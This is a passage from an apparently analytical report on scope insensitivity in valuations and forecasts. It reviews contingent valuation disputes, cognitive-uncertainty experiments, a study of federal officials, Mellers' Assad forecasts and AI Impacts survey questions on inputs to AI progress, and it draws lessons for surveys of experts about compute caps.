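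Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that respondents were buying moral satisfaction, a "warm glow" from contributing to a good cause, and that a small cause provides about as much of it as a large one. Carson answered that economists should not concern themselves with motives, as long as people would really pay. This is a fair defence of using the sums to measure what a government could collect, but it is less helpful to a government deciding whether to protect one lake or a hundred.

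Peter Diamond and colleagues, also working for Exxon, asked separate groups in 1993 what they would pay to keep logging out of one of three wilderness areas in the western United States: Selway-Bitterroot (1.3 million acres), Bob Marshall (1.0 million) or Washakie (0.7 million). The statistical test gave a p-value of 0.42, and the team concluded that acreage made no difference to the answers.

That test ignored the order of the areas by size. Carson and Nicholas Flores fitted a line to the same data and found that payments did rise with acreage (p = 0.01), and the data were even consistent with payments in direct proportion to acreage. The same survey also covered a much wider range of sizes. People offered an average of $28.54 to protect Selway-Bitterroot and $78.90 to protect all 57 areas, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Selway-Bitterroot has roughly a tenth of the total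 acreage, so the elasticity is about 0.44. Of the industry-funded experiments, this one supports the claim that people ignore size the least. The conclusion can also depend heavily on which sizes are compared. The largest of the three single areas was less than twice the size of the smallest, so even people who cared about acreage would have given fairly similar answers.

### The official panel and Carson's count

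In its 1993 report, the NOAA panel on contingent valuation mentioned only a few studies, including the bird survey. According to Desvousges, the survey figured prominently in the panel's decision to require a scope test with separate groups of respondents. The panel did not reject contingent valuation. It recommended careful pretesting, in-person interviews and yes-or-no questions in the form of a referendum.

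Carson searched the literature and listed more than 30 studies since 1984 in which separate groups paid significantly different amounts for goods of different scope. Critics had said that almost nobody apart from Kahneman and the Exxon teams had run such a test. Nineteen of the studies concerned goods with substantial nonuse value, the kind that critics considered hopeless. The strongest were two large surveys that used in-person interviews and extensive visual aids, one on mining near Australia's Kakadu National Park and one on helping damaged natural resources recover faster.

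Carson's list refutes the claim that people always ignore size, but it doesn't measure how often they respond to it. He set out to find studies that contradicted the claim, accepted results at the 10 per cent significance level and included his own reanalyses of the wilderness data and of Schkade and Payne's. A study could also qualify with one significant comparison out of several. In one such study, people would pay less to preserve all of Kentucky's horse farms than three quarters of them, probably because they did not believe that anyone could save them all. Heberlein and colleagues counted 22 studies from his review, of which four failed to show sensitivity to size and two had mixed results. They compared this to a theory of gravity that fails for one rock in five.

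Carson blamed the failures on small samples, confusing descriptions, doubts about whether large programmes would go ahead, and quick interviews in malls or by telephone. In one of his examples, a survey about toxic chemicals in fish showed no difference between a partial and a complete information programme until the researcher rewrote the survey to be easier to understand. Confusing wording can hide a real response, but if researchers rewrite only the surveys that fail, the published record will overstate how often people respond to size. Readers cannot tell how often this has happened.

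He also pointed to indirect evidence. For goods such as outdoor recreation, which affect people's spending, he and other economists had compared survey values with values inferred from behaviour. Across 616 comparisons from 83 studies, the correlation was between 0.83 and 0.98, depending on how they treated extreme values and weighted the data. Such a high correlation would be hard to explain if people named much the same sum whatever they were asked to value. But expensive and cheap trips differ in many ways besides size, and none of the comparisons covers nonuse values, which the dispute is mainly about.

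### Reasons to pay more for less

Heberlein and colleagues questioned the scope test itself. They draw on a theory in social psychology that treats the sum a person names as an intention, which depends on what the person feels and knows about the thing being valued. Someone who knows a local lake well and thinks about it every day may care about it more than about a thousand lakes elsewhere. If that person offers more for the one lake than for all the lakes in the region, the answer fails the scope test without being careless or false.

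To study this, they surveyed property owners in two counties in northern Wisconsin about four subjects, each with a smaller and a larger version:

- water quality in one well-known chain of lakes, or in all of the more than 2,300 lakes in the two counties;
- a population of 300 wolves, or of 800;
- biodiversity in the two counties, or in all of northern Wisconsin;
- a reduction in spearfishing by Chippewa Indians, which had caused bitter local conflict, in the chain of lakes or in all the lakes.

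A postal questionnaire first measured how much people knew, thought and cared about each version. Interviewers then telephoned them twice, two weeks apart. In the first call, they asked how much people would pay for one version of each subject, and in the second, how much they would pay for the other. 617 people completed every stage. Because everyone priced both versions, the researchers could test each person's answers separately. The delay made it harder for people to adjust the second price to match the first.

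Heberlein and colleagues published the full results in 2005, and they supported part of the argument. As Lopes and Kipperberg summarise them, people who knew more about local biodiversity, liked it more and had more experience of it valued it more highly than biodiversity across the wider region. Some respondents preferred more wolves, while others preferred fewer. A person who welcomes 300 wolves may not want 800, and the average value across both groups can stay the same as the number of wolves rises, even if each respondent pays close attention to that number.

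If researchers could attribute any failed scope test to local attachment, no survey would ever fail. The Wisconsin design guards against this by recording attitudes before asking about money, so attachment isn't brought up only after willingness to pay turns out to be flat. The attachment argument also applies better to some goods than to others. Few shoppers in Atlanta, for example, can have felt closer to 2,000 anonymous ducks in a distant state than to 200,000.

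Carson describes a case in which more of the measured quantity was not always better. A survey asked people to value three successive rises in the water level of Mono Lake in California. They valued the first two highly and the third very little. The third rise would have toppled many of the limestone towers for which the lake is famous, so their answers showed close attention to the details. Judged by the water level alone, the last answer would have seemed insensitive to scope.

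### How much response is enough

The NOAA panel did not intend its test to be purely statistical. In comments published in 1994, members of the panel complained that any statistical definition of sensitivity depends "(foolishly) on the sample size". They considered a survey unreliable if its answers were "implausibly unresponsive" to the scale of the damage, but gave no figure for what was plausible.

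Diamond proposed an *adding-up test* based on economic theory. In the case of the birds, one group would say how much they would pay to cover ponds that kill 20,000 birds. A second group would be told that those ponds were already covered, and would say how much they would pay to cover the ponds that kill the other 180,000. A third would say how much they would pay for the whole programme. The first two amounts should add up to the third, apart from a small effect of having less money left after the first payment. The test allows for diminishing value, since the second group values the additional birds on top of those already safe. Its main drawback is the cost of extra groups and a more complicated survey. Lopes and Kipperberg note that researchers rarely use it.

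Carson was sceptical of earlier attempts to derive the right amount of scope sensitivity from theory. He cited work showing that Diamond's calculation for the bird survey treated saving birds from death in oil as equivalent to adding the same number to the population. Many people would see a difference, since they may object to the oil as well as to the loss of birds. Under another standard description of preferences, the amounts people would pay need not add up in the way Diamond required.

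Desvousges returned to the subject in 2012 with Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train, arguing that most scope tests had checked only whether answers changed, not whether they changed enough. They doubted that answers had changed enough in a survey by Chapman and colleagues that had passed the ordinary test. Chapman and colleagues defended their survey in a 2016 reply. The two sides could disagree about the same data because they had no agreed benchmark for how much answers should change.

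### Oil spills off Arctic Norway

Lopes and Kipperberg's survey about the Lofoten islands shows how much a measured response can depend on respondents' beliefs and on how analysts treat the data. In 2013, 1,400 members of a Norwegian web panel read that a shipping accident would certainly cause an oil spill there within ten years unless the government took extra precautions. Each person was shown one of four spills, with a map, the length of coastline it would pollute (from 5 kilometres for the smallest spill to 400 for the largest), and the number of birds and seals it would kill. Respondents then said whether their household would pay a specified annual tax increase, between 100 and 2,500 kroner, to prevent the spill.

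| | Small | Medium | Large | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate (kroner) | 1,086 | 1,418 | 1,639 | 1,869 |
| Respondents' average probability of the spill | 54% | 43% | 33% | 27% |
| Estimate at equal probabilities (kroner) | 1,020 | 1,225 | 2,015 | 2,394 |
| Estimate without an assumed distribution (kroner) | 1,141 | 1,138 | 1,124 | 1,327 |

In the main estimate, people would pay 72 per cent more to prevent the very large spill than the small one. The survey presented the spill as certain, but respondents on average gave the small one a 54 per cent chance of happening and the very large one only 27 per cent. If they thought the very large spill was half as likely, they had good reason to offer less to prevent it than its size alone would warrant.

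Lopes and Kipperberg also estimated what people would pay if they considered all four spills equally likely. The gap between payments for the smallest and largest spills grew from 72 to 135 per cent. The p-value for a difference across all four sizes fell from 0.14 to 0.09, which is significant only at the 10 per cent level. This is some of the clearest evidence that disbelief can make answers less sensitive to the size of a spill, but it is not conclusive. Respondents gave their probabilities after answering the question about the tax, so those who had refused to pay may have justified their refusal by calling the spill unlikely.

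Most of the other explanations they tested made little difference. Accounting for income, earlier visits to Lofoten or experience with oil spills did not make the response to size clearer. Adjusting for people who paid out of general charity made the proportional response larger but did not strengthen the statistical evidence for it.

The choice of statistical method mattered as much as any of these. The main estimate assumes that the sums people would pay follow a normal distribution. Without that assumption, the gap between the estimates for the smallest and largest spills shrinks from 72 per cent to 16 per cent, though it is still statistically significant, and the estimates for the first three sizes are almost identical. The main analysis also leaves out a quarter of the respondents because of the reasons they gave for their answers. When they are included, the amount people would pay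 depends less on the size of the spill.

Even the elasticity depends on the formula. Lopes and Kipperberg report 0.27 for the smallest and largest spills and regard 0.2 as adequate. They calculate percentage changes from the midpoint between the two sizes, which makes an 80-fold difference in coastline look much smaller than it does on a logarithmic scale. Calculated with logarithms, the elasticity is about 0.12, or 0.19 at equal probabilities. The survey therefore passes their threshold with the midpoint formula but fails it with the logarithmic one, though only narrowly after the correction for disbelief.

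### What carries over to forecasts

Like the shoppers asked about the birds, forecasters can have only a vague idea of the size of an intervention. "A severe cap on compute" and "a mild cap" are no more precise than "less than 1 percent" of the birds. Even an exact figure may mean little to someone who has no idea what AI companies could do with the remaining compute.

Disbelief in the scenario is also a problem for forecasts, and may be worse among experts, who have their own opinions about which policies are feasible. If they forecast for a weaker treaty than the one in the question without saying so, much as the Norwegians stated what they would pay to prevent a less likely spill than the one described, an analyst would wrongly conclude that they had ignored the numbers.

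Surveys of AI experts are also likely to have too little statistical power. The bird survey had nearly 300 usable answers for each size and still could not reliably detect a 20% difference. AI experts are much harder to recruit than shoppers, and their forecasts for the same milestone can differ by decades. A few forecasts of 2100 can distort the average as badly as a few offers of $5,000 did in the bird survey.

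Limited budgets and diminishing value can explain why people offer about the same amount to save 2,000 or 200,000 birds, but they can't explain why a forecast barely changes with the intervention. Forecasters also don't get a warm glow, the satisfaction people get from giving, when they name a year. The closest equivalent would be an expert who states a high probability of disaster to show concern about AI, whatever safeguard the question describes, but that would be a fault in the forecast rather than a legitimate preference.

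## Judgment experiments with the public, officials and forecasters

If experts give the same date under mild and severe caps on compute, and their views on AI progress don't justify it, the cause is probably how they turned the question into an answer. There are two main accounts of how this happens.

### A typical image or an unsure answer

In Daniel Kahneman's account, people judge a typical image and neglect quantity and duration. Someone who reads that 2,000 birds die in oil ponds pictures one oiled bird and offers a sum that matches the feeling it evokes. The sum hardly changes for 200,000 birds because the picture is the same. Someone asked how likely a regime is to fall within three months pictures it collapsing, judges how well that picture fits the news, and reports the fit as a probability without considering the deadline.

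The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran large forecasting tournaments with Barbara Mellers, treats scope insensitivity as a case of *attribute substitution*, in which people replace a hard question with an easier one. In *Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock 2015), he compares it to a puzzle about floods. Half of an audience judges the chance that a flood somewhere in North America will kill at least 1,000 people in the next thirty years. The other half judges the chance of such a flood after an earthquake makes a dam collapse. The second event can't be more likely, because it is a special case of the first, but it makes a better story. A survey that described a severe cap on compute with a vivid story and a mild cap with a bare number would have the same problem, because the story could change the answers as much as the size of the cap does.

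Enke, Graeber and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Attenuation*, propose a different account. People may notice the number and agree that it matters, yet still be unsure what answer it calls for. They make a rough estimate, don't fully trust it, and move towards whatever they would have said before they saw the number:

answer = λ × noisy estimate + (1 − λ) × default

The weight λ, which lies between zero and one, equals τ²/(τ² + σ²), where σ is the typical error in the person's estimate and τ is how far the right answer typically lies from the default. The noisier the estimate, the smaller λ is and the closer the answer stays to the default.

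In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the mild compute cap from the start of the report delays the year-long project by 14 months, and the severe cap delays it by 126. Suppose an expert accepts that model but has to apply it in their head, and would guess a delay of 40 months, give or take 30, for a cap of unknown size. λ is 0.5 if the errors in their mental arithmetic are also about 30 months, and 0.2 if the errors are about 60 months.

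| Weight on own estimate | Delay, mild cap (months) | Delay, severe cap (months) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 (no noise) | 14 | 126 | 112 |
| λ = 0.5 | 27 | 83 | 56 |
| λ = 0.2 | 35 | 57 | 22 |
| λ = 0 (default only) | 40 | 40 | 0 |

These are average answers, and any one expert's would scatter around them. The expert with λ = 0.2 believes that the severe cap causes nine times the delay, but gives answers that differ by a factor of 1.6. Leaning on the default is reasonable for someone whose arithmetic is unreliable, because it makes their errors smaller on average. But an analyst who reads the answers as the expert's view of compute will wrongly conclude that the expert thinks severity matters little.

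### Evidence that would separate the accounts

Kahneman's account and the attenuation model both predict flat answers, so a flat average doesn't favor either. The attenuation model also predicts that the least certain people will give the flattest answers. Kahneman's account gives no reason to expect this, because people who answer from an image do so quickly and may feel sure of their answer. Under the attenuation model, unsure people should also answer too high when the size is small and too low when it is large, as in the table, so their line should cross the confident people's line somewhere in the middle.

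Abstract tasks are another way to separate the effect of a typical image from the difficulty of the arithmetic. If people respond too little to a number in an allocation problem with no victim or drama to picture, a typical image can't be the reason. Experimenters could also change one factor at a time. They could add a photograph of an oiled bird, which changes the image but not the difficulty of the arithmetic, or do the arithmetic for people without changing the image. Showing two sizes side by side is less informative because it draws attention to size and makes the calculation easier.

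Both accounts may be true, since an image could supply the default and uncertainty could determine how far people move from it. Enke and colleagues take no position on where the uncertainty comes from, and they mention that their equation can describe someone who starts from an anchor and adjusts.

### Thirty experiments on certainty

Enke and colleagues ran their 30 main experiments in spring 2024 on Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. Including a few follow-up experiments, 8,199 people made 88,829 decisions. In nearly every experiment, each person made eleven decisions that differed in one number, such as a wage, an interest rate or the number of patients a treatment would help. The tests were therefore internal, meaning they compared each person's own answers, although each number appeared on its own screen and the design encouraged people to treat each decision separately.

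After each decision, participants used a slider from 0 to 100 per cent to show how certain they were that their best decision lay in a narrow band around the one they had made. For example, someone who had agreed to do 12 small tasks at a certain wage said how certain they were that doing between 11 and 13 was "actually your best decision, given your preferences". In tasks with a correct answer, the best decision was the one that earned the largest bonus. *Cognitive uncertainty* is 100 per cent minus the stated certainty. It measures doubt about one's own reasoning, and a comprehension question checked that participants did not confuse this with doubt about the outside world. Forecasters need the same distinction, because they may not know whether a regime will fall and still be confident that 15 per cent is the right probability on the evidence they have.

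In 28 of the 30 experiments, or 93 per cent, people responded less to the number when they were less certain. In the other two, the effect was close to zero. The paper's abstract somewhat overstates the result by calling the relationship significant in 93 per cent of experiments, since only 24 of the 28 results were significant at the 5 per cent level and two more at the 10 per cent level. On average, going from no uncertainty to 50 per cent uncertainty reduced the response to the number by a third. In 26 experiments, the response lines for certain and uncertain people crossed, as the attenuation model predicts.

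Most of the effect came from differences among each person's own decisions rather than differences between attentive and bored participants. When Enke and colleagues replaced each decision's uncertainty with the person's average over all of their decisions, the reduction fell from 33 per cent to 9. The same participant could therefore respond strongly to one number and weakly to the next.

Part of the reason is that some numbers make a problem easy. Deciding how much to work is easy when the wage is zero, for example. Participants were most certain at such points, which are usually at the end of the range, and their answers changed fastest near them. Further away, they were less certain and their answers changed more slowly. This makes saturation harder to detect in forecasts. If experts distinguish sharply between no cap and a small cap but barely between two large ones, they may believe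 that most of the possible effect has already happened, or they may simply find the large caps harder to think about.

Eight of the experiments had objectively correct answers, so preferences could not explain a weak response. In one, participants divided 135 hours of training between two horses and received a share of each horse's prize money, with the two shares always adding up to 90 per cent. The best plan gave each horse time in proportion to its share, so a 10 per cent share called for 15 hours and an 80 per cent share for 120. On average, participants adjusted the hours too little as the shares changed. They also responded too little in the other seven tasks, and in all eight the response was weaker when they were uncertain. Their uncertainty was also correlated with the size of their errors (0.31 on average). These results are the best evidence in the study that attenuation is separate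 from judgment by typical image, since it is hard to see what image would make someone give a horse too many hours at a low share and too few at a high one.

### The forecasting and policy tasks

One of the eight tasks was to forecast the next value of an asset. The asset's change in each period was a weighted average of its previous change and a fixed trend of +5. The weight on the previous change, called persistence, varied from 0 to 100 per cent. If the asset has just risen by 15, it will rise by 7 next with persistence of 20 per cent, and by 13 with persistence of 80 per cent. Someone who responds to persistence half as much as they should, around the midpoint of 10, will forecast rises of 8.5 and 11.5. Participants' forecasts were compressed in this way, even though they could earn a bonus for getting close to the correct value.

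Enke and colleagues expected participants to find both ends of the persistence range easy. Participants did find it easy when the next change repeated the last one (100 per cent persistence), but not when it equalled the trend (0 per cent). A comprehension question in the first version of the experiment had steered people towards a wrong shortcut, so the researchers discarded those data, changed the process and ran the experiment again.

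This task tests whether people can combine two known quantities. Participants knew the rule exactly, whereas experts who forecast AI progress disagree about the rule. In another task, which was closer to a real forecast, people predicted what $100 in a stock market fund would be worth after periods ranging from zero hours to seven years. People who were less certain again responded less to the length of the period, but this was one of the weakest results in the study and was not statistically significant.

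The policy-evaluation task gave the strongest statistical result of the 30 tasks. Participants rated their support for a hypothetical policy that would raise household incomes but also raise inflation by between zero and about 20 per cent. Support fell as inflation rose, but less steeply among participants who were unsure of their rating. They supported the policy less than confident participants did when inflation was low, and more when it was high. A task that asked how much the government should pay to cure a disease affecting between zero and 100,000 people gave the third-strongest result.

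In both tasks, participants judged what a policy is worth rather than what it will do, so the study is stronger evidence about valuations than about forecasts. Its participants were not experts in either. The study also measured uncertainty without controlling it. People with weak opinions about inflation might be both unsure and unresponsive for a reason unrelated to difficulty. Enke and colleagues find this implausible as a general explanation, because it would require a separate coincidence in each field and could not apply to tasks with correct answers.

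In five experiments, participants offered ten times the usual incentive responded no more strongly than those offered the usual amount. In two tasks, the researchers had people first consider a very small and a very large value, with mixed results.

### Officials who price government programmes

People whose job is to weigh evidence might do better than paid survey takers. Toma and Bell (2022, *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*) tested 191 employees of 22 US federal agencies who develop or interpret evidence about programmes, or decide which programmes to adopt. Most were senior. The 191 were 13 per cent of the 1,469 people invited, and people interested in evidence were probably the most likely to accept, so the results may overstate how well officials in general would do.

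Each official read descriptions of six hypothetical programmes, such as community care for people with Alzheimer's disease. For each programme, three bullet points gave the number of people reached, how long the effects lasted, and whether the measured result was the final goal or a step towards it. The official then chose the highest cost at which the programme would be worth funding, from a list running from less than $1,000 to $1 billion.

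Toma and Bell combined the three facts into person-years of impact. Suppose a programme reaches a million people and gets one in ten to click on an advertisement for a health group, and one in 100 of those who click join. If the effect lasts a year, the impact is 1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1,000 person-years. Toma and Bell changed one fact at a time to make four versions of every programme, with impacts 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 times the lowest. Different officials saw different versions of the same programme.

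*Understanding and Improving How Policymakers Respond to Program Impact*, published by the Office of Evaluation Sciences, the federal office that ran the survey, reports that the elasticity of the officials' valuations with respect to impact was 0.33, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.45. At 0.33, officials valued a programme with a thousand times the impact only about ten times as much, though the interval means the figure could be anywhere from about 4 to 22 times. Doubling the impact raised the valuation by about 26 per cent. The paper gives 33 per cent, but it uses a shortcut that only works for small changes.

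Officials responded most to how long the effects lasted, with an elasticity of 0.58. The elasticity was 0.24 for the number of people reached, which is the closest match to the number of birds. Toma and Bell suggest that days, months and years are easier to grasp than large numbers of people.

A sample of 500 members of the US public had a lower elasticity than the officials, 0.21, which means that a thousandfold difference in impact produced only about a fourfold difference in response. The gap between the public and the officials could easily be due to chance (p = 0.147), so the experiment does not establish that officials respond more to impact than other people do. Officials who received programmes from their own field responded more strongly than other officials, but Toma and Bell did not assign familiar programmes at random, so these officials may have differed from the others in other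 ways.

Officials also varied widely in how much they responded to impact. The most responsive quarter raised their valuations nearly in proportion to impact, while the least responsive quarter gave almost the same valuation for the smallest and largest impacts. Some of that spread is noise, because Toma and Bell sorted people using only six answers each. Still, an average elasticity of 0.33 may not describe a typical official, since it could result from a third of officials responding in proportion to impact and the rest not responding at all.

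### Preferences, confusion and decision aids

An elasticity below one isn't necessarily a mistake. An official might gain from launching a new programme however many people it helps, or might care about its political appeal. Toma and Bell therefore treat elasticity as the product of two weights: *w*, how much the official cares about impact compared with everything else, and λ, as in the attenuation model. An elasticity of 0.33 could come from an official who translates impact into dollars accurately but cares only moderately about it (*w* = 0.33, λ = 1), or from one who cares only about impact but can't accurately translate it into dollars (*w* = 1, λ = 0.33).

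To separate the two, they tried making the problem easier without changing what was at stake. One decision aid showed the highest-impact version of a programme beside one of the other three versions, which raised the elasticity by 0.26. The other, an "impact calculator", showed the annual cost per person helped next to every price on the list. It raised the elasticity by 0.20, although officials could have worked out that cost from the bullet points. A regression that treated the two aids as one also found a gain of 0.20. When impact differed a thousandfold, dollar valuations differed roughly sixtyfold with the side-by-side display and fortyfold with the calculator.

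If the aids left officials' preferences unchanged, *w* must have been at least 0.59, the elasticity that officials reached with the side-by-side display. Their λ without the aids was then at most 0.56, so difficulty, rather than preference, caused a large part of the flatness. The assumption is questionable because officials who see the cost per person may infer that they ought to care about it, and because the calculator makes one rule, paying a fixed amount per person helped, very easy to follow. Toma and Bell warn that people may give too much weight to whatever a display makes easy to judge.

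In a follow-up, Toma and Bell asked 250 members of the public how much a programme's value should rise when its impact rises tenfold. The typical answer was tenfold, and participants guessed that other people's valuations would rise about ninefold. The measured elasticities imply that actual valuations rose about 2.1-fold among officials and 1.6-fold among the public. People seem to endorse a rule they don't follow and to overestimate how closely others follow it.

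The aids worked mainly by lowering the valuations of weak programmes. Officials gave the strongest programmes about the same value with or without help, so without it they had been overvaluing the weak ones. The side-by-side display made officials distinguish sharply between the stronger and the weaker programme on the screen, but they still made little distinction among the three lower levels. Officials who had used an aid did no better when they went back to judging programmes without one. *Understanding and increasing policymakers' sensitivity to program impact* (Toma and Bell, 2024), the journal version of the research, also reports that decision aids make people more responsive to impact.

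The calculator result fits the attenuation model better than Kahneman's account, because the calculator did the arithmetic and left the description of the programme unchanged. The evidence on certainty is mixed. Among officials, the elasticity of valuations to impact was about 0.06 higher for every additional ten points of certainty, but Toma and Bell found no such relationship among the public. On average, members of the public were more certain than officials but, if anything, responded less to impact. A short numeracy test predicted their response much better than certainty did. People who don't know they are confused won't report it, so asking forecasters how certain they are could miss some of those whose answers vary least with scope.

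### Assad's fall in three months or six

People can disagree about how much a valuation should change with scope. Mellers avoided most of this problem by varying the deadline of a forecast. In the book *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe how, during the Syrian civil war, she asked some forecasters whether Bashar al-Assad's regime would fall within the next three months, and others whether it would fall within six. Nobody answered both versions, so the test was external. Kahneman predicted that the deadline would make no difference. He expected forecasters to weigh the reasons for a collapse, such as mass defections from the army, against the reasons for survival, such as Assad's powerful allies, and to base their probability on that balance whatever the time limit.

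| | Within three months | Within six months | Six months at a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 40% | 41% | 64% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 28% |

The last column extends each group's three-month answer at a constant hazard. By that standard, superforecasters made most of the adjustment and ordinary forecasters made almost none. (In his *Edge* class, Tetlock gives the periods as six and twelve months. The longer period is twice the shorter one either way, so the last column would be the same.)

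The hazard may not have been constant. In early 2012 the rebels had momentum and fighting had reached the capital, so a regime that survived those months was probably sturdier than it looked. Suppose a forecaster thought the regime was equally likely to be safe or brittle, and that a brittle regime had a 30 per cent chance of falling in any three months. The correct forecasts would then be 15 per cent for three months and 25.5 per cent for six, very close to the superforecasters' answers. Their shortfall from 28 per cent is therefore not evidence of insensitivity.

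The ordinary forecasters are much harder to defend in this way. Their answers imply that the regime had a 40 per cent chance of collapsing in the first three months but, if it survived them, a less than 2 per cent chance of collapsing in the next three. To believe that, someone would have to think the regime was either almost certain to fall within weeks or almost certain to last. The arguments about defections and allies give little reason to think so.

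The regime survived until December 2024, so the superforecasters were closer to the truth at both deadlines, but they would have been closer even if they had said 15 per cent both times. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show that they took the length of the period into account, but their response to the deadline does. Tetlock and Gardner suggest that they also considered other time frames the question could have used. They may instead have started with how often regimes like Assad's fall in a year, which builds time into the forecast.

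The result is consistent with both explanations of flat answers. Ordinary forecasters may have judged an image of collapse, or they may have been so unsure how to adjust for time that they stayed near a default of about 40 per cent. Asking them how certain they were after each forecast would have helped to distinguish the two, but the book doesn't mention any such question. The passage also omits the number of forecasters in each group, so readers can't tell how much of the difference between one percentage point and nine is due to chance.

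A 2015 paper by Mellers and colleagues covers more questions of this kind. Ordinary forecasters also responded too little to the time frame on those questions, but they did respond. The 40 and 41 per cent that writers usually quote are therefore an extreme case. Someone planning a similar test with AI experts should expect a partial response, which takes many more forecasters to distinguish from a full response than a complete lack of response would.

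## AI researchers asked about half the effort, funding or data

The largest surveys of AI researchers include five questions about how much less progress AI would have made with less of an input, such as researchers, money or data. Each question covers only one size of cut, so the answers can't show whether respondents take size into account. But they indicate how much respondents think each input matters, which implies an answer for every other size.

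AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023 and kept most of the questions the same. The 2016 survey had 352 respondents. For the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the group emailed about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences, and 738 (17 per cent) replied. Each person received a random subset of the questions, so each question had far fewer than 738 answers.

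### Five inputs, one size each

For the question about researchers, respondents imagined that "only half as much researcher effort" had gone into AI over the past decade, for instance 500 researchers instead of 1,000 of the same quality. They then estimated how much less AI's capabilities would have improved. The median answer was 25 per cent less.

Three other questions also asked about halving an input. The median answer was 35 per cent less progress with half the funding, so that a typical laboratory had $10 million a year instead of $20 million. It was 50 per cent less both for half as much work on training datasets and for half as much progress in algorithms. The fifth question asked people to imagine that the cost of computing hardware had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20, and the median answer was 60 per cent less progress.

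These answers reflect what researchers believed about roughly 2012 to 2022, before ChatGPT was released and before AI did much AI research itself. They may be a poor guide to how much each input matters now.

The 2023 survey offered respondents $50 each and received answers from 2,778 researchers from six conferences and journals, 15 per cent of those contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) presents the answers about inputs as a chart. Slower falls in hardware cost again had the largest expected effect, while fewer researchers and slower algorithmic progress had the smallest. Opinions on every input varied widely. Katja Grace of AI Impacts wrote in July 2025 that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon", in a reply to AlexChalk's forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025).

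### What the answers imply for other sizes

If progress follows a power law in each input, one answer is enough to calculate the elasticity. For someone who expects 25 per cent less progress with half the researchers, the elasticity is log 0.75 / log 0.5, or about 0.42. Halving the number of researchers again should leave 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56 of the original progress, so the same person should expect 44 per cent less progress with a quarter of the researchers.

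The hardware question involves a cut of more than half. If hardware costs fall by a factor of 5 instead of 20, a dollar buys a quarter as much hardware at the end of the period, so the elasticity is log 0.4 / log 0.25, or about 0.66.

| Input | Implied elasticity | Progress lost if half remains | If a quarter remains | If a tenth remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher effort | 0.42 | 25% (median answer) | 44% | 62% |
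| Funding | 0.62 | 35% (median answer) | 58% | 76% |
| Hardware per dollar | 0.66 | 37% | 60% (median answer) | 78% |
| Work on datasets | 1.00 | 50% (median answer) | 75% | 90% |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.00 | 50% (median answer) | 75% | 90% |

Hardware ranked first in the survey partly because its question described the largest cut. At half the hardware per dollar, the power law gives a loss of 37 per cent, about the same as for half the funding and less than for datasets or algorithms. Comparing the five medians without accounting for the size of each cut would suggest that researchers thought hardware mattered most.

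The hardware elasticity is also the least certain of the five. The gap between real and hypothetical costs grows from nothing at the start of the period to a factor of 2 halfway through and a factor of 4 at the end. If the midpoint represents the whole period better than the endpoint does, the elasticity doubles to 1.3 and hardware again ranks first.

The survey's figure for researchers, 0.42, is about twice METR's midpoint of 0.2 for labour, while its figure for hardware, 0.66, is close to METR's 0.7 for compute. These comparisons don't show which figures are right.

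None of this shows that the respondents would have given the answers in the table. One researcher might say 25, 44 and 62 per cent for a half, a quarter and a tenth as many researchers. Another might say 25 per cent all three times, because they expect a moderate slowdown from "fewer researchers" whatever the number. Both would answer 25 per cent to the AI Impacts question, which asked only about half. Comparing answers across the five inputs doesn't distinguish these researchers either, because a difference between the answers for funding and datasets may come entirely from beliefs about how much each input matters.

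### What "less progress" leaves open

The questions do not give a unit for progress, and the same answer can mean very different things in different units. If METR's time horizon doubled every seven months for 70 months, it would double ten times and grow by a factor of about 1,000. "25 per cent less progress" could mean 7.5 doublings instead of ten, which would put AI 17.5 months behind. It could also mean a final horizon that is 25 per cent shorter, which would put AI only about three months behind.

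A test that asked about several sizes of reduction would have the same problem. If some respondents count doublings and others think of what the final system can do, an analyst can't tell how much delay their percentages represent. A respondent who changed units between the question about a half and the question about a quarter could appear insensitive to size while describing two very different delays.

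Whether the medians are consistent with each other also depends on the unit of progress. If progress means doublings of effective compute, and better algorithms and more hardware each contribute some of them, then halving algorithmic progress would remove half of the algorithms' contribution. The total could fall by 50 per cent only if hardware contributed nothing. But the median respondent also thought that slower falls in hardware cost would remove 60 per cent of progress. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, where hardware also drives the discovery of algorithms, the answer to the hardware question is about 46 per cent, because a fivefold fall in cost is 54 per cent of a twentyfold fall on a logarithmic scale.

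Each researcher may have been consistent, since the two medians may come from different people, and someone who measures progress by what AI can do for users could defend both. But an analyst still can't put all five medians into one simple model of AI progress.

The questions also overlap. Funding pays for researchers and hardware, so half the budget might mean half of each. Under the elasticities in the table, halving both would reduce progress by 53 per cent, yet the median answer for funding was 35 per cent. Respondents may have thought that laboratories would cut waste first, or that salaries would fall and most researchers would stay. They may also have responded to the general idea of less money without working out what the money buys.

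Some respondents probably misunderstood the task. In the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report many more answers of 0 and 100 per cent than they expected, for every input. Taken literally, 100 per cent means that AI would have made no progress with half as much of the input. Anyone who gives that answer for half the input cannot give a higher one for a quarter of it, so a test with several sizes of reduction would count them as insensitive even if they had only misread the question.

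### Conflicting answers in the same surveys

Other parts of the surveys show how much the answers depend on wording. AI Impacts asked one group for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity, and another group for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes the same outcome. The second is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, but in 2022 the median answer was 10 per cent for the second question and 5 per cent for the first.

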